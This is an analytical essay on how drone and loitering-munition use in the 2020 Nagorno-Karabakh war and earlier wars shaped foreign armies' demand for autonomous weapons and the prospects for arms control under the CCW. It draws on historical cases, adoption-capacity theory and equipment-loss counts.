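# How Battlefield Demonstrations Shape Military Demand for Autonomy and the Prospects of Arms Control

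## What counts as a battlefield demonstration?

A battlefield demonstration is a use of a weapon in war that outsiders can see and that changes what they believe about the weapon's value or the harm it does. A government that sees one may want to buy the weapon, defend against it, or regulate it. The idea matters today mostly because of drones and weapons that choose their own targets, which diplomats have been discussing at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014.

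A well-known example is the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous territory inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders that Armenians had held since 1994. Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over it for 44 days in the autumn of 2020. Azerbaijan used footage from its drones' high-definition cameras as propaganda. Clips of strikes on Armenian soldiers and vehicles ran online and on digital billboards in Baku, the capital, according to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Foreign armies were watching too. BAKS (2021), the German government's academy for security policy, noted that military analysts followed the fighting closely for clues about future wars. The French defence research institute IRSEM assessed the war's lessons for aviation. *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, by the Royal Air Force officer Whelan, described clip after clip of air-defence vehicles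 blowing up, often with their radars still turning.

Did pictures like these make other armies want such weapons, and later more autonomous ones? Did they make governments less willing to accept limits?

A weapons test cannot show how a weapon performs in combat, because the developer sets the conditions and nobody is trying hard to defeat the weapon. At a sales display, the seller decides what the customer sees. A parade shows only that a state owns a weapon. Azerbaijan held one in Baku a month after the ceasefire and displayed one of each Israeli and Turkish drone on a truck, but this added nothing to what the war had shown about the drones' performance.

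That last boundary is not firm, though. Whelan calls the war a "shop window" for systems that had already proved themselves elsewhere. The side that films a war also chooses what to show, so footage of a drone that missed, or that crashed when its radio link failed, was unlikely to be made public. The NATO Defense College observed that both governments hid their mistakes and put out false information. A fuller account took more than a year to emerge.

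Because the definition depends on what people believe, a demonstration can mislead, and one war can demonstrate different things to different people. Germany's defence minister, Kramp-Karrenbauer, in *Second Keynote Speech by German Federal Minister of Defence*, called Karabakh the "first real drone war". The military analyst Kofman (2020) considered it more evolutionary than revolutionary, and saw in it an old lesson about what airpower does to ground forces with poor air defences. CSIS drew its main lesson from Armenia's air defences, most of which were obsolete Soviet systems that could not reach the drones' altitude. It therefore helps to distinguish what a weapon did, what observers concluded, and what states did next. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses a related term, "demonstration point", for the moment when a military innovation's potential becomes plain to other states.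 A battlefield demonstration can also show the harm a weapon does, as when pictures of maimed civilians turn people against it.

### Drones, and who picks the target

Three kinds of weapon come up often. An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that releases munitions and returns. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which Azerbaijan flew, can stay up for many hours and carries its munitions under its wings. A loitering munition waits over an area and then dives on a target in a one-way attack. The Israeli Harop can wait for about six hours. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small craft that a pilot steers using video from its camera, often into a vehicle or a trench.

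None of these names settles how much the machine decides. For that, a ladder with three rungs is more useful:

- **Remote control.** A person finds the target on a screen, chooses it, and directs the attack. The TB2 works this way, and so does a basic FPV drone.
- **Terminal guidance.** A person usually still chooses the target, but software steers the weapon over the last stretch and can carry on if the radio link fails.
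- **Selection by the machine.** A person switches the weapon on, perhaps after setting an area and a type of target. The weapon then picks out a particular target and attacks it with no further human action. This is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

Newer weapons are not always more autonomous. The Harpy homed in by itself on any air-defence radar that was transmitting. Its successor, the Harop, added cameras through which an operator can look for targets, so the operator has more to do, according to Whelan's account of the two weapons.

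Diplomats often use a different vocabulary, which *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) sets out. A human "in the loop" must approve each use of lethal force, while a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can intervene once the system is running. These terms describe a person's power to stop an attack, whereas the ladder describes who picks the target, so a weapon on the top rung may or may not have a supervisor. Decision-support systems fall outside the ladder. They propose or rank targets for people, who then order the attack, possibly with a bomb that has no autonomy.

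States have not agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) quotes two leading proposals. The International Committee of the Red Cross's definition covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Geneva expert group's draft text is similar but refers to systems that "identify and/or select, and engage a target". If a person selects a tank and software must recognise it again during the final dive, the software has arguably identified a target, so the "or" might bring some terminal guidance within the definition. The draft also leaves room to exclude certain types of system later.

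A successful drone attack is therefore not necessarily evidence that autonomy works. The Karabakh videos mostly showed people attacking by remote control. The fighting in the Syrian province of Idlib earlier in 2020 was, if anything, evidence against autonomy. Turkish TB2s, also remotely controlled and helped by electronic jamming, reportedly destroyed about seven Russian-built SA-22 air-defence systems, which had a mode for firing without human involvement. Whelan concludes that the SA-22 at the very least underperformed in that mode, but allows that crews could also have operated it by hand.

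Autonomy is also hard to see on video, because a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or software kept the weapon on target in the last two seconds. Creutz writes that it remains unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have ever killed anyone in battle, and that neither states nor manufacturers seem willing to say whether the best-known suspected cases qualify. Outsiders may therefore form beliefs about autonomy from footage of weapons that were not autonomous.

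Success with remote-controlled drones can lead indirectly to demand for autonomy. Remote control needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. According to CSIS, a Russian system disrupted Azerbaijan's drones for four days. Successful drone attacks give opponents a reason to jam, and jamming gives the drones' owners a reason to want a weapon that can finish the attack on its own. This mechanism is plausible, but it involves an extra step that needs its own evidence.

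### What governments can limit, and how

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) distinguishes four kinds of arms control, which apply at different points in a weapon's life. Non-proliferation measures try to stop the underlying technology from spreading, usually through export controls. Bans on possession, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile a weapon even though they could make it. Limits on numbers let states keep a weapon but cap the quantity. Rules on use restrict what an army may do with a weapon in war, and sometimes forbid its use entirely, without limiting what states may own.

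Arms control can also vary in legal form. It can be a binding treaty, customary law that grows out of what states do, a political declaration without legal force, or occasionally just a tacit understanding between enemies. Scharre and Lamberth count it as successful when states actually hold back, with or without a signed text. They regard a weapon's military value as the biggest single influence on whether states want limits at all. If they are right, a spectacular success in war should hurt the prospects of arms control, because it raises the value that states see in the weapon.

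The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had 128 member states in late 2026. It aims to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. The rules on particular weapons are in five attached protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A protocol can combine different forms of control. The one on blinding lasers bans both using them and transferring them to anyone, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Any member may propose a new protocol at any time, and the original hope was that a sixth would cover autonomous weapons. Members hold a review conference every five years, and since 2016 they have had a Group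 of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which prepares texts for them.

The CCW decides by consensus, which *The meaning of consensus in the context of multilateral disarmament* (2026) defines as the absence of a formal objection. A state can therefore let a text through and still put its reservations on record. In practice, one determined state can block almost anything, including procedure. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation, and the members met informally instead, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at the review conference in November 2026, Russia's objection was enough to change "negotiate" to "elaborate" in the experts' new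 mandate.

Weak rules, like strong ones, can fail to win consensus. In 2011 CCW states failed to agree on a US-backed text on cluster munitions that critics thought would legitimise their continued use (Kimball, *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*).

The CCW's output is therefore a poor gauge of what governments want, because the lack of a treaty may reflect the views of only two or three states. When the 2026 conference declined to open treaty negotiations, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to a count by campaigners cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States may also join a consensus without enthusiasm. A state's willingness to limit a weapon is easier to judge from what it proposes, how it votes in the UN General Assembly (where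 a majority suffices), and what it refrains from building or using.

### Telling a war's effect from everything else

A demonstration might affect demand for a weapon, which is visible in doctrine (an armed force's official account of how it intends to fight), budgets and orders. It might also affect willingness to limit the weapon, but higher demand does not necessarily mean less willingness. Germany's defence ministry wanted armed drones in 2020, and the Lieber Institute lists Germany among the states that favour a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. These positions are compatible because a state can want remote-controlled aircraft and still support a rule against machines that choose their own targets.

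It is harder to establish that a demonstration caused a change in budgets or diplomatic positions, because these also respond to threats, elections and plans made before the war began. In the November 2020 speech that mentioned the "drone war", Kramp-Karrenbauer also spoke of the American presidential election, a Chinese trade agreement, Russian missiles and the pandemic. The minister welcomed funding for the European eurodrone project alongside funding for a fighter jet and a helicopter, and did not link any of it to Karabakh. A few weeks later the Social Democrats, the junior partner in the governing coalition, blocked the plan to arm Germany's drones, as the Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported. The speech alone would suggest that the war had made a deep impression, but the decision could mean that it had made none or that party politics had outweighed it.

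Timing is the first thing to check, because a war can only have caused a change that came after it and departed from the path the state was already on. In July 2020, two months before the Karabakh war, the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, said of Turkey's drone operations in Syria and Libya that "the implications are game-changing", according to Daily Sabah's *Turkey’s use of UAVs in Syria, Libya 'game-changing,' UK defense secretary says* (2020). A British drone programme from 2021 might owe something to Karabakh, but the date alone cannot show that. Large purchases also take years to prepare, so an order placed very soon after a war may reflect earlier planning more than the war.

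The reasons officials give for a decision are some evidence of a war's influence, but ministers like to cite a famous war in support of what they already wanted. The evidence is better when an official document names a specific gap that the war exposed, and better still when the admission is awkward for whoever makes it. Daily Sabah (2021) quoted Lieutenant Colonel Michael Karl of a German military think tank as saying that the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, "would hardly have stood a chance" against Azerbaijan in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war. His remark is decent evidence of what one officer believed, but it does not show that Germany changed anything.

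The most persuasive evidence would come from comparing states that were more and less exposed to the war. If two countries have similar threats and budgets, and only the one that studied the war closely changes course, the war is a likely cause. If both change, a cause they share is more likely. Clean comparisons are rare because anyone can watch the videos, so exposure has to mean something like having the same equipment as the loser, or a neighbour armed like the winner. A rougher test is to compare the different countries that bought the same weapon. After the war, Poland, Morocco, Niger and Turkmenistan all bought the TB2 or agreed to, according to Whelan. Fear of Russia might explain Poland's order but is unlikely to explain Niger's. The drone's low price could explain both, although it was already cheap before the war.

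It also matters whether the change fits what the war showed. A state that took the air-defence lesson from Karabakh should be buying short-range air defences, and one that buys only drones has drawn a different lesson or is following fashion. Sales figures are especially misleading here, because a weapon's reputation from earlier wars can keep it selling after newer evidence counts against it. The TB2 did less well in Ukraine in 2022 than people had expected, but its maker, Baykar, had its best sales year to that point. Plakoudas and Sofitis set out to explain this paradox.

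Diplomatic positions need the same checks. A government that rejected a treaty before a war and still rejects it afterwards has not shown that the war changed its mind, even if its delegates now cite the battlefield. Stronger evidence would be a government switching sides or quietly dropping an argument it used to make.

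## How does success in one war change other armies?

A weapon's success in one war changes a foreign army only after several steps. News of the results has to get out, and foreign officers have to decide what it means. Some of them then have to argue for the weapon at home, their government has to buy it, and the army has to rewrite its doctrine and retrain its soldiers. The process can stop at any step, and it has often stopped long after the information arrived.

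### From the battlefield to the training ground

A weapon's performance in war can mislead other armies if the army using it handles it badly. France had high hopes for the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, when it went to war with Prussia in 1870. French commanders placed the guns beside their field artillery, where longer-ranged Prussian cannon often destroyed them before they could fire. This discredited machine guns as military weapons, according to *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college (Kenda 2005). But a weapon that fails as artillery may still be very useful to infantry.

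Outsiders also see only part of a war. The one Ottoman officer with the Japanese army in 1904 and 1905 saw only the army to which he was attached (Akyuz 2021). Governments further restrict what outsiders can learn. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a study of secret military capabilities, explains that revealing a capability can impress an adversary but also lets the adversary prepare against it. The choice depends on how unusual the capability is and how the adversary is likely to respond. The defence analyst Evan Montgomery has written about states that stage demonstrations because others would otherwise doubt their strength. Foreign armies should discount such displays, since the state staging them wants to look strong.

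Officers may decide that a weapon's success in one war does not apply to them. After using Gatling guns, which were hand-cranked machine guns, against the Zulus in 1879, Lord Chelmsford concluded that the guns belonged with the infantry and could cover the last stage of an attack. But senior British officers tended to dismiss such colonial experience, Kenda writes, because they did not think it applied to a war between European armies.

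An officer who is convinced of a new weapon's value still needs influence to get it adopted, and the weapon may threaten the people who have that influence. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, describes the US Air Force as dominated by fighter pilots and rather hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft. He also blames bureaucratic resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers autonomously.

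Purchases can also fail because of price or reliability. Britain told most makers of early machine guns, in effect, to return when the weapon worked properly. Manufacturers today try to answer such doubts by advertising weapons as "combat-proven", and the Turkish TB2 is the best-known recent drone to have sold on its war record. A war record gives a buyer evidence that a test cannot, and it helps an officer who wants the weapon justify it to a sceptical finance ministry. But any weapon that has been fired in a war can be called combat-proven. The SA-22 air-defence systems that Turkish drones reportedly destroyed in Idlib had also seen combat. The label doesn't show how capable the enemy was, how many of the weapons the user lost, or how much training the crews had, and the seller often knows more about these things than the buyer.

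A weapon's combat record also depends partly on the skill of the people who used it, which buyers do not acquire with the weapon. Buying the equipment may therefore change little about how an army fights. In August 2026, the Carnegie Endowment found that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran but had not fundamentally changed how the United States fights. It attributed slow adoption to cultural norms, slow political and bureaucratic processes, and a weakened industrial base.

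### Money and organisation

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), is meant to explain why some states complete these last steps and others do not. It starts at an innovation's demonstration point, which for the atomic bomb was the bombing of Hiroshima. After that, the innovation's spread depends largely on two requirements.

Financial intensity is the money that adoption takes. It depends mainly on the price of each unit, and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses. Organisational capital is an armed force's capacity for change. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz estimates it from three things: how narrowly the force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long ago its country last changed regime or lost a major war. Change should be hard for a force that has a narrow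 task, spends little on experiments, and serves a country that has long had neither a regime change nor a major defeat.

If an innovation needs a lot of money or organisational capital, it should spread more slowly and fewer states should attempt it. A state that attempts it succeeds if it has more of both than the innovation requires. Expensive innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power, while cheap ones threaten it. The pioneer keeps its lead for longer when an innovation requires a lot of organisational capital.

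On this account, flexibility decides who adopts cheap weapons that demand large changes in organisation, because almost anyone can afford them. Young organisations should adopt them early, and old, successful ones late or never. Horowitz's example is suicide bombing, which costs little but changes how a group recruits and trains. Before its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa, al-Qaeda sent operatives to learn from the Lebanese group Hezbollah, as Horowitz recounts in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010). Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, and Hezbollah's 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut was well known, but al-Qaeda still needed practical instruction. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt the tactic.

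Aircraft carriers are the book's example of an innovation that is both expensive and organisationally demanding. The Royal Navy invented them near the end of the First World War. It was the world's best at fighting with battleships, and saw carriers mostly as bases for planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022) attributes this idea in the United States to field experiments, war games and pressure from naval aviators. The idea therefore came before Pearl Harbor in 1941 and Midway in 1942, the battles that proved it.

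After those battles every navy knew what carriers could do, but few managed to adopt them. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, despite having money and naval expertise, as Al Jundi's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* notes. In 2018 Horowitz wrote that China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Most naval powers gave up competing, sided with the United States, or looked for ways to sink carriers. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book quotes Horowitz calling submarines and anti-ship missiles a "vastly more preferred strategy" for most countries. A weapon's success can thus create more demand for defences against it than for the weapon itself.

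The Yale reviewer objects that Horowitz defines success so strictly that even France's carrier, the *Charles de Gaulle*, seems to fall short. The reviewer also finds organisational capital so loosely defined that the argument risks being circular, with a navy's success taken as proof that it had the capacity to succeed.

### Unable, or unwilling?

Suicide bombing was the case on which Horowitz tested the theory statistically. He compared 233 terrorist groups and found that younger ones were more likely to adopt it. In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea and Mauro Gilli corrected what they saw as flaws in his research design, and the support for the theory disappeared.

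Gilli and Gilli objected that Horowitz measured a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted a single year counted as 23 years old. The measure also favoured Horowitz's theory, because 18 of the 41 groups that used suicide attacks had formed after 11 September 2001, when the tactic was already famous. More fundamentally, Horowitz had assumed that every group had an interest in the tactic, and so treated any group that did not use it as unable to. Gilli and Gilli proposed that groups adopt it when they face armies that are hard to hit in other ways, which they measured by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. When they included that number, a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

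Horowitz replied that founding year is the right measure because the theory is about whether a group formed before or after suicide bombing's debut in 1981. He argued that armoured vehicles reveal little about a group's incentives, because suicide bombers generally attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations. The vehicle data also stopped in 2001, before the decade in which suicide bombing was most prominent. He ran new tests with a different measure of age. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) granted that their vehicle measure was imperfect. But they answered that if founding year matters, the theory may be capturing how much suicide bombing a group had seen others do, which has nothing to do with flexibility.

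Gilli and Gilli seem to be right about motive, and their point applies equally to armies. An army that does not copy a weapon may be unable to, or may not want it. This objection is weaker for the carrier case, since the Soviet navy plainly wanted carriers.

Gilli and Gilli accept that organisation matters in general. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) they emphasised industrial, organisational and infrastructural obstacles, and judged fears about the spread of drone warfare "significantly exaggerated". Since then the TB2 has sold widely and small drones have become common in Ukraine. The obstacles they described now seem to apply more to using drones well than to acquiring them.

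Culture also affects what an army copies. Emily Goldman's *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) examines why countries adopt different military technologies and ideas even though they learn about them through the innovator's example and cross-border networks. Horowitz thinks Goldman's work on the Ottoman Empire shows the value of measuring how open a military culture is. Measuring this before an innovation spreads would help, because afterwards it is tempting to call every army that adopted it "open". Culture can also lead armies to copy too much. Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish army after independence as evidence that armies often imitate the form of stronger ones even when it does not serve them.

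### Manchuria, 1904–1905

The Russo-Japanese War is a good test of how reliably armies learn from other countries' wars, because the major powers sent officers to watch it and a much larger war followed within ten years. It was one of the few wars before 1914 in which two large modern armies both had machine guns. According to HistoryNet, it also involved trenches, barbed wire, rapid-fire artillery and hundreds of thousands of casualties. Japan's five-month siege of Port Arthur anticipated the trench warfare of the First World War, but most observers focused on other things, according to The Diplomat's *Siege of Port Arthur* (2014).

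Machine guns impressed Russian officers during the Russo-Japanese War. Their commander in Manchuria, General Kuropatkin, ordered 657 in 1904 and received 62. He later recommended one for every company and wanted them to advance with attacking troops. By then he had lost his command in disgrace, and the army ignored most of his advice, but a new war minister, General Rediger, also pushed for machine guns. Kenda's figures imply that Russia had 64 machine guns before the war and more than 900 by the end of 1906.

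Others took nearly the opposite lesson from the same war. In 1910 Brigadier General Lancelot Kiggell of the British general staff said that the fighting in Manchuria had refuted the idea that firearms alone would decide battles, and that victory was won "by the bayonet, or by the fear of it". His reading had some basis, since Japan had attacked, suffered terribly and won. According to Akyuz, many observers also went home admiring Japanese military culture and urged their own armies to emulate it. The US War Department was not persuaded to adopt machine guns widely. It thought they used too much ammunition, hit too little and broke down too often, according to the historian David Armstrong, whose account Kenda summarises.

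This happened even though armies had studied the war. The French general staff alone wrote sixteen sets of notes on its lessons between December 1905 and March 1907, according to Tachikawa's *The Russo-Japanese War Seen from France*.

In 1914 machine guns and artillery stopped massed infantry attacks, and the armies on the Western Front dug in. Kenda concludes that the five armies in the thesis had generally failed to apply the lessons of Manchuria and that the machine gun's impact took them completely by surprise. This seems too strong for Russia, which had bought many machine guns. In *Lessons Not Learned*, an article in Austria's military journal, Wenger agrees that close observers on both sides of the front failed to draw the necessary conclusions.

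Hindsight may make the failure to learn from the Russo-Japanese War look simpler than it was. Greenwood (2020), in *America's Future Commanders Observed the Russo-Japanese War*, notes that writers trying to explain the slaughter of the First World War treated Manchuria as the warning that everyone had ignored. Nordlund (2013), in *The Spirit of the Age*, argues that the First World War has distorted historians' view of how Europeans interpreted the Russo-Japanese War. An officer in 1906 could not know which features of a war in East Asia would recur in Europe. The general staffs did receive the facts, and where they failed to learn, it was mostly in interpreting them. The British preference for the bayonet, for example, predated the war that was taken to confirm it.

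### Sinai and the Golan, 1973

Egypt had studied its defeat in the Six Day War of 1967 before it and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The historian and former Israeli president Chaim Herzog, quoted by the maritime security website CIMSEC, writes that Egypt responded by building a dense "wall" of missiles along the Suez Canal against Israel's aircraft, and by giving every level of its army anti-tank weapons. Small teams of Egyptian infantry with Soviet-made Sagger guided missiles stopped Israeli tanks from as far as two kilometres away. The Israelis broke through only when their tanks attacked together with infantry and artillery. In about three weeks the two sides lost more tanks and artillery than the US Army had in Europe.

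The US Army, just out of Vietnam, took a great interest in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. A study group went to the Middle East and in July 1974 reported on 162 issues. General William DePuy, who ran the army's new Training and Doctrine Command, feared that such a long report would lose its impact in the bureaucracy, so he sent the chief of staff his own conclusions. He argued that modern weapons had made the battlefield far more lethal, and that the army would have to win the first battles of a short war, probably while outnumbered. Tanks were still decisive but needed infantry, artillery and air defence working closely with them. In 1976 the army published a new manual along these lines, and its doctrine became known as Active Defense.

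Three years is fast for a large army, and it helped that DePuy had authority over training, doctrine and equipment requirements. But he had held many of these ideas since the Second World War, and he treated Korea and Vietnam as exceptions. He thought the war supported the case for an armoured infantry vehicle, but that vehicle was already one of the army's top purchasing priorities. There is better evidence that the war changed the army's plans for a new main tank. A task force had begun work on the requirements in 1972, and the war made obsolete much of what the task force had drawn from earlier conflicts, according to Defense Media Network's *U.S. Armor Developments*.

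The manual's doctrine was also a strange lesson to take from Israel's recovery. It put defence above attack and firepower above manoeuvre, as Tovy points out in *Manifestations of the Egyptian Army's Actions in the US Army's 1976 Edition*, whereas the Israelis kept attacking even in defensive battles. On 8 October they launched large counterattacks on both fronts, which failed in Sinai but succeeded on the Golan Heights. American officers argued over the manual for years, and in 1982 the army replaced Active Defense with a more offensive doctrine, AirLand Battle. The U.S. Army's *Active Defense gives way to AirLand Battle* presents this change as part of the army's recovery from Vietnam.

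The war DePuy was preparing for, against the Soviet Union in Europe, never came. The nearest test came in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait after about a hundred hours of ground fighting. The US Army's new tanks and training did well. But the victory is little evidence for the 1976 doctrine, because the Americans were no longer using it, and Iraq was a weaker opponent that had already been under air attack for weeks.

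The narrower lesson, that infantry with guided missiles can stop tanks, has held up better. *An Ode to the Sagger Drill* (Kim, Webster and colleagues, 2023) describes a video that a Ukrainian special forces unit posted in February 2023 of its missiles hitting a Russian armoured column. It also describes how small Hezbollah teams used such missiles successfully against the Israeli army in Lebanon in 2006. The Israeli army had faced the same problem in Sinai in 1973, and it changed its doctrine again after a critical official report on the Lebanon war.

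## What did the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war show, and who acted on it?

A month after the ceasefire, Kofman (2020) remarked in *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* that American planners had never stopped looking for another war as instructive as the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. Karabakh was an obvious candidate because two armies with tanks, artillery and ballistic missiles fought each other, and the attacker won within six weeks in mountains that had favoured the defence. Kofman, like many analysts, had expected the terrain to matter more and Armenia to do much better.

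### Forty-four days

When the first war over Karabakh ended in 1994, Armenian forces held all or part of the territory and seven surrounding districts, according to Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization. In April 2016 the two sides fought again for four days, and hundreds died. Azerbaijan already had Harop loitering munitions. Whelan recounts that one reportedly hit a bus and killed seven Armenian soldiers.

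Armenia had therefore seen the weapon four years before the war, but it did little in response. It bought four Russian Su-30 fighters and, in January 2020, second-hand Osa air-defence vehicles from Jordan, a Soviet type it already had. Its officers may have thought they had the problem under control. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) quotes an Armenian general who announced, after a few days of clashes in July 2020, that the army had destroyed more than a dozen Israeli-made attack drones.

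Azerbaijan received its first TB2 drones in the summer of 2020. CSIS cites reports that Azerbaijan bought them as late as June, which left little time to train crews. Some observers have suggested that Turkish personnel flew them throughout the war.

Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September. It struck first in the north, but its main effort was in the south, where the ground is flatter. The early assaults went badly. While the war was still going on, Jack Watling and Sidharth Kaushal described the pattern of losses in *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Azerbaijan's losses were mostly in the units attacking at the front. Armenia also lost people far behind the front, because drones and long-range artillery hit command posts, supplies and troops on their way to the fighting. Armenian units fought well at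 close quarters but weakened as fewer reinforcements and supplies reached them.

Kofman puts the turning point about two weeks into the war. Azerbaijani troops took several weeks to secure some 70 kilometres of southern lowland, according to the military writer John Antal in European Security & Defence. They then turned north towards Shusha, a hilltop town above the Karabakh capital. When Shusha fell, Armenia accepted a Russian-brokered truce. Armenia lost the seven districts surrounding Karabakh, and nearly 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in, Dawn reported.

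In December Azerbaijan gave its first official death toll, 2,783 soldiers, with more than 100 missing. Armenia's toll was at least 2,718, according to AP. Hecht later put the Armenian dead and missing at almost 4,000.

### How the weapons worked together

Azerbaijan began by fitting old An-2 biplanes, a slow Soviet type used in farming, with remote controls and flying them towards the front as bait. Armenian crews who switched on their radars to engage them gave away their positions, which TB2 drones, loitering munitions or artillery then attacked.

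The TB2 could drop small guided bombs from eight to ten kilometres away, beyond the reach of most short-range air defences. It could also send live video to gunners, who used it to aim ordinary artillery and unguided rockets. Watling and Kaushal thought this turned cheap, old weapons into deadly long-range ones.

Most of Armenia's air defences could do little against the TB2 drone. The Strela-10 and the Osa could not reach a target of its size at the height it flew. The bigger Kub, Krug and S-300 systems were designed for larger and faster aircraft. Hecht thinks only the modern Tor posed a real threat, and Armenia apparently had six. Azerbaijani operators watched one Tor from a safe distance until its crew folded the antenna and drove it into a garage. The operators then attacked it with several loitering munitions.

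Turkish jamming and fighter aircraft made the drones safer still. Turkey's KORAL system reportedly interfered with Armenian radars, and Whelan gives electronic warfare much of the credit for the drones' survival. The evidence for KORAL's role is thin, however, since Whelan and Antal cite only reports of its use. Turkish F-16 fighters also stayed in Azerbaijan after a joint exercise. Armenia never used its Su-30s in the war, though in theory they could easily have shot down slow drones.

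### How the Harop finds a target

A crew launches the Harop from a canister on a truck or ship, and it flies itself to its search area. An operator watches its camera feed over a satellite link and selects a target, according to FlightGlobal. The Harop then dives at the target and detonates its 23-kilogram warhead. If the operator calls off the attack, it goes back to circling and can try again.

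The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HAROP* (2025), advertises both "autonomous platform operation" and "man-in-the-loop attack". These phrases are compatible if the Harop flies and searches on its own and a person decides whether to strike. On that reading, a person chose each target, and the Harop was not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

But accounts differ on whether the Harop can also attack without an operator choosing the target. Airforce Technology describes a second mode in which it homes in on radar signals, as the older Harpy does. The manufacturer, IAI, lists only a camera seeker in its 2025 brochure. Mönch's *Operational Loitering Munition for Naval Applications* likewise describes the Harpy as homing in on radar and the Harop as using cameras. IAI is probably the better authority on its own product, although its brochure may not describe the version that Azerbaijan flew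 in 2020.

The disagreement matters because, if Azerbaijan's Harops had a radar-homing mode and used it, the weapon itself selected the target in some of the war's most famous strikes. The videos cannot settle the question, because a radar that is still turning when it explodes is consistent with both accounts.

### Counting the wrecks

The best public record of losses comes from Oryx (2020), a group of researchers who list a vehicle or weapon only if they have a photograph or video of it. They list 1,676 Armenian items and 243 Azerbaijani ones. The table counts the individual entries for destroyed Armenian equipment, grouped by the weapon that Oryx says destroyed it. Its sums differ by a few from Oryx's own totals.

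| Armenian equipment destroyed | Total | TB2 | Loitering munition | Spike anti-tank missile | No cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 144 | 85 | 13 | 23 | 23 |
| Towed guns | 143 | 131 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Rocket launchers | 75 | 61 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Air-defence missile systems | 33 | 19 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Radars | 14 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The TB2 did most of the recorded damage, above all to artillery. Loitering munitions destroyed far fewer targets, but these included the most valuable ones. When Oryx gives a cause for the loss of an S-300, Kub or Tor missile launcher, the cause is always a loitering munition.

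The list also includes 796 captured Armenian items, almost as many as the 844 destroyed. Soldiers have to reach equipment to capture it, so close to half of Armenia's recorded losses depended on a ground advance, even if fear of drones had made some crews abandon their vehicles.

These counts have several biases. Azerbaijan published only its hits, so nobody can work out its success rate from the videos. Drones, unlike howitzers, film their own strikes, which inflates their share of the documented losses. And Armenia had no comparable fleet of armed drones to film Azerbaijani losses. Oryx's list suggests that Armenia lost about seven times as much equipment as Azerbaijan, yet the two sides lost similar numbers of soldiers. Some of the equipment gap is real, but some of it probably reflects Azerbaijan's greater ability to film its strikes.

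Even the TB2 column is uncertain. TB2s filmed most of the published videos, including some that show loitering munitions hitting their targets, so Hecht warns that it is not always clear which weapon did the damage.

Governments also choose when to publish. Milliyyet carried a study arguing that Azerbaijan used drone videos on social media to keep up morale at home, especially at uncertain moments. Azerbaijan's written claims were less reliable than the videos. By 7 October it had claimed 61 air-defence targets, and two days later it cut the total to 27 without explanation. The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) reprinted Oryx's count in early November and warned readers to treat it with considerable caution. The count then stood at 177 Armenian tanks, and it later rose to 255 as more footage appeared.

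Hecht made the most careful attempt to work with such data. He found 563 confirmed kills by drones, 75% of the filmed losses that he compared with Azerbaijan's official total. If drones caused none of the unfilmed losses, their share of the official total was about 45%. The true share is probably between these two figures, if the official total is roughly right. Even the lower figure is a very large share for a few types of weapon.

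### Did the drones win the war?

Antal calls the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war the first modern war "primarily decided by unmanned weapons" and compares its significance with that of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. In his account, drones found and destroyed Armenian forces before most close combat could begin, and Azerbaijani soldiers then occupied the ground. Some of his numbers are too high. He writes that videos confirm drone strikes on as many as 185 tanks, whereas Oryx credits drones of all kinds with 98.

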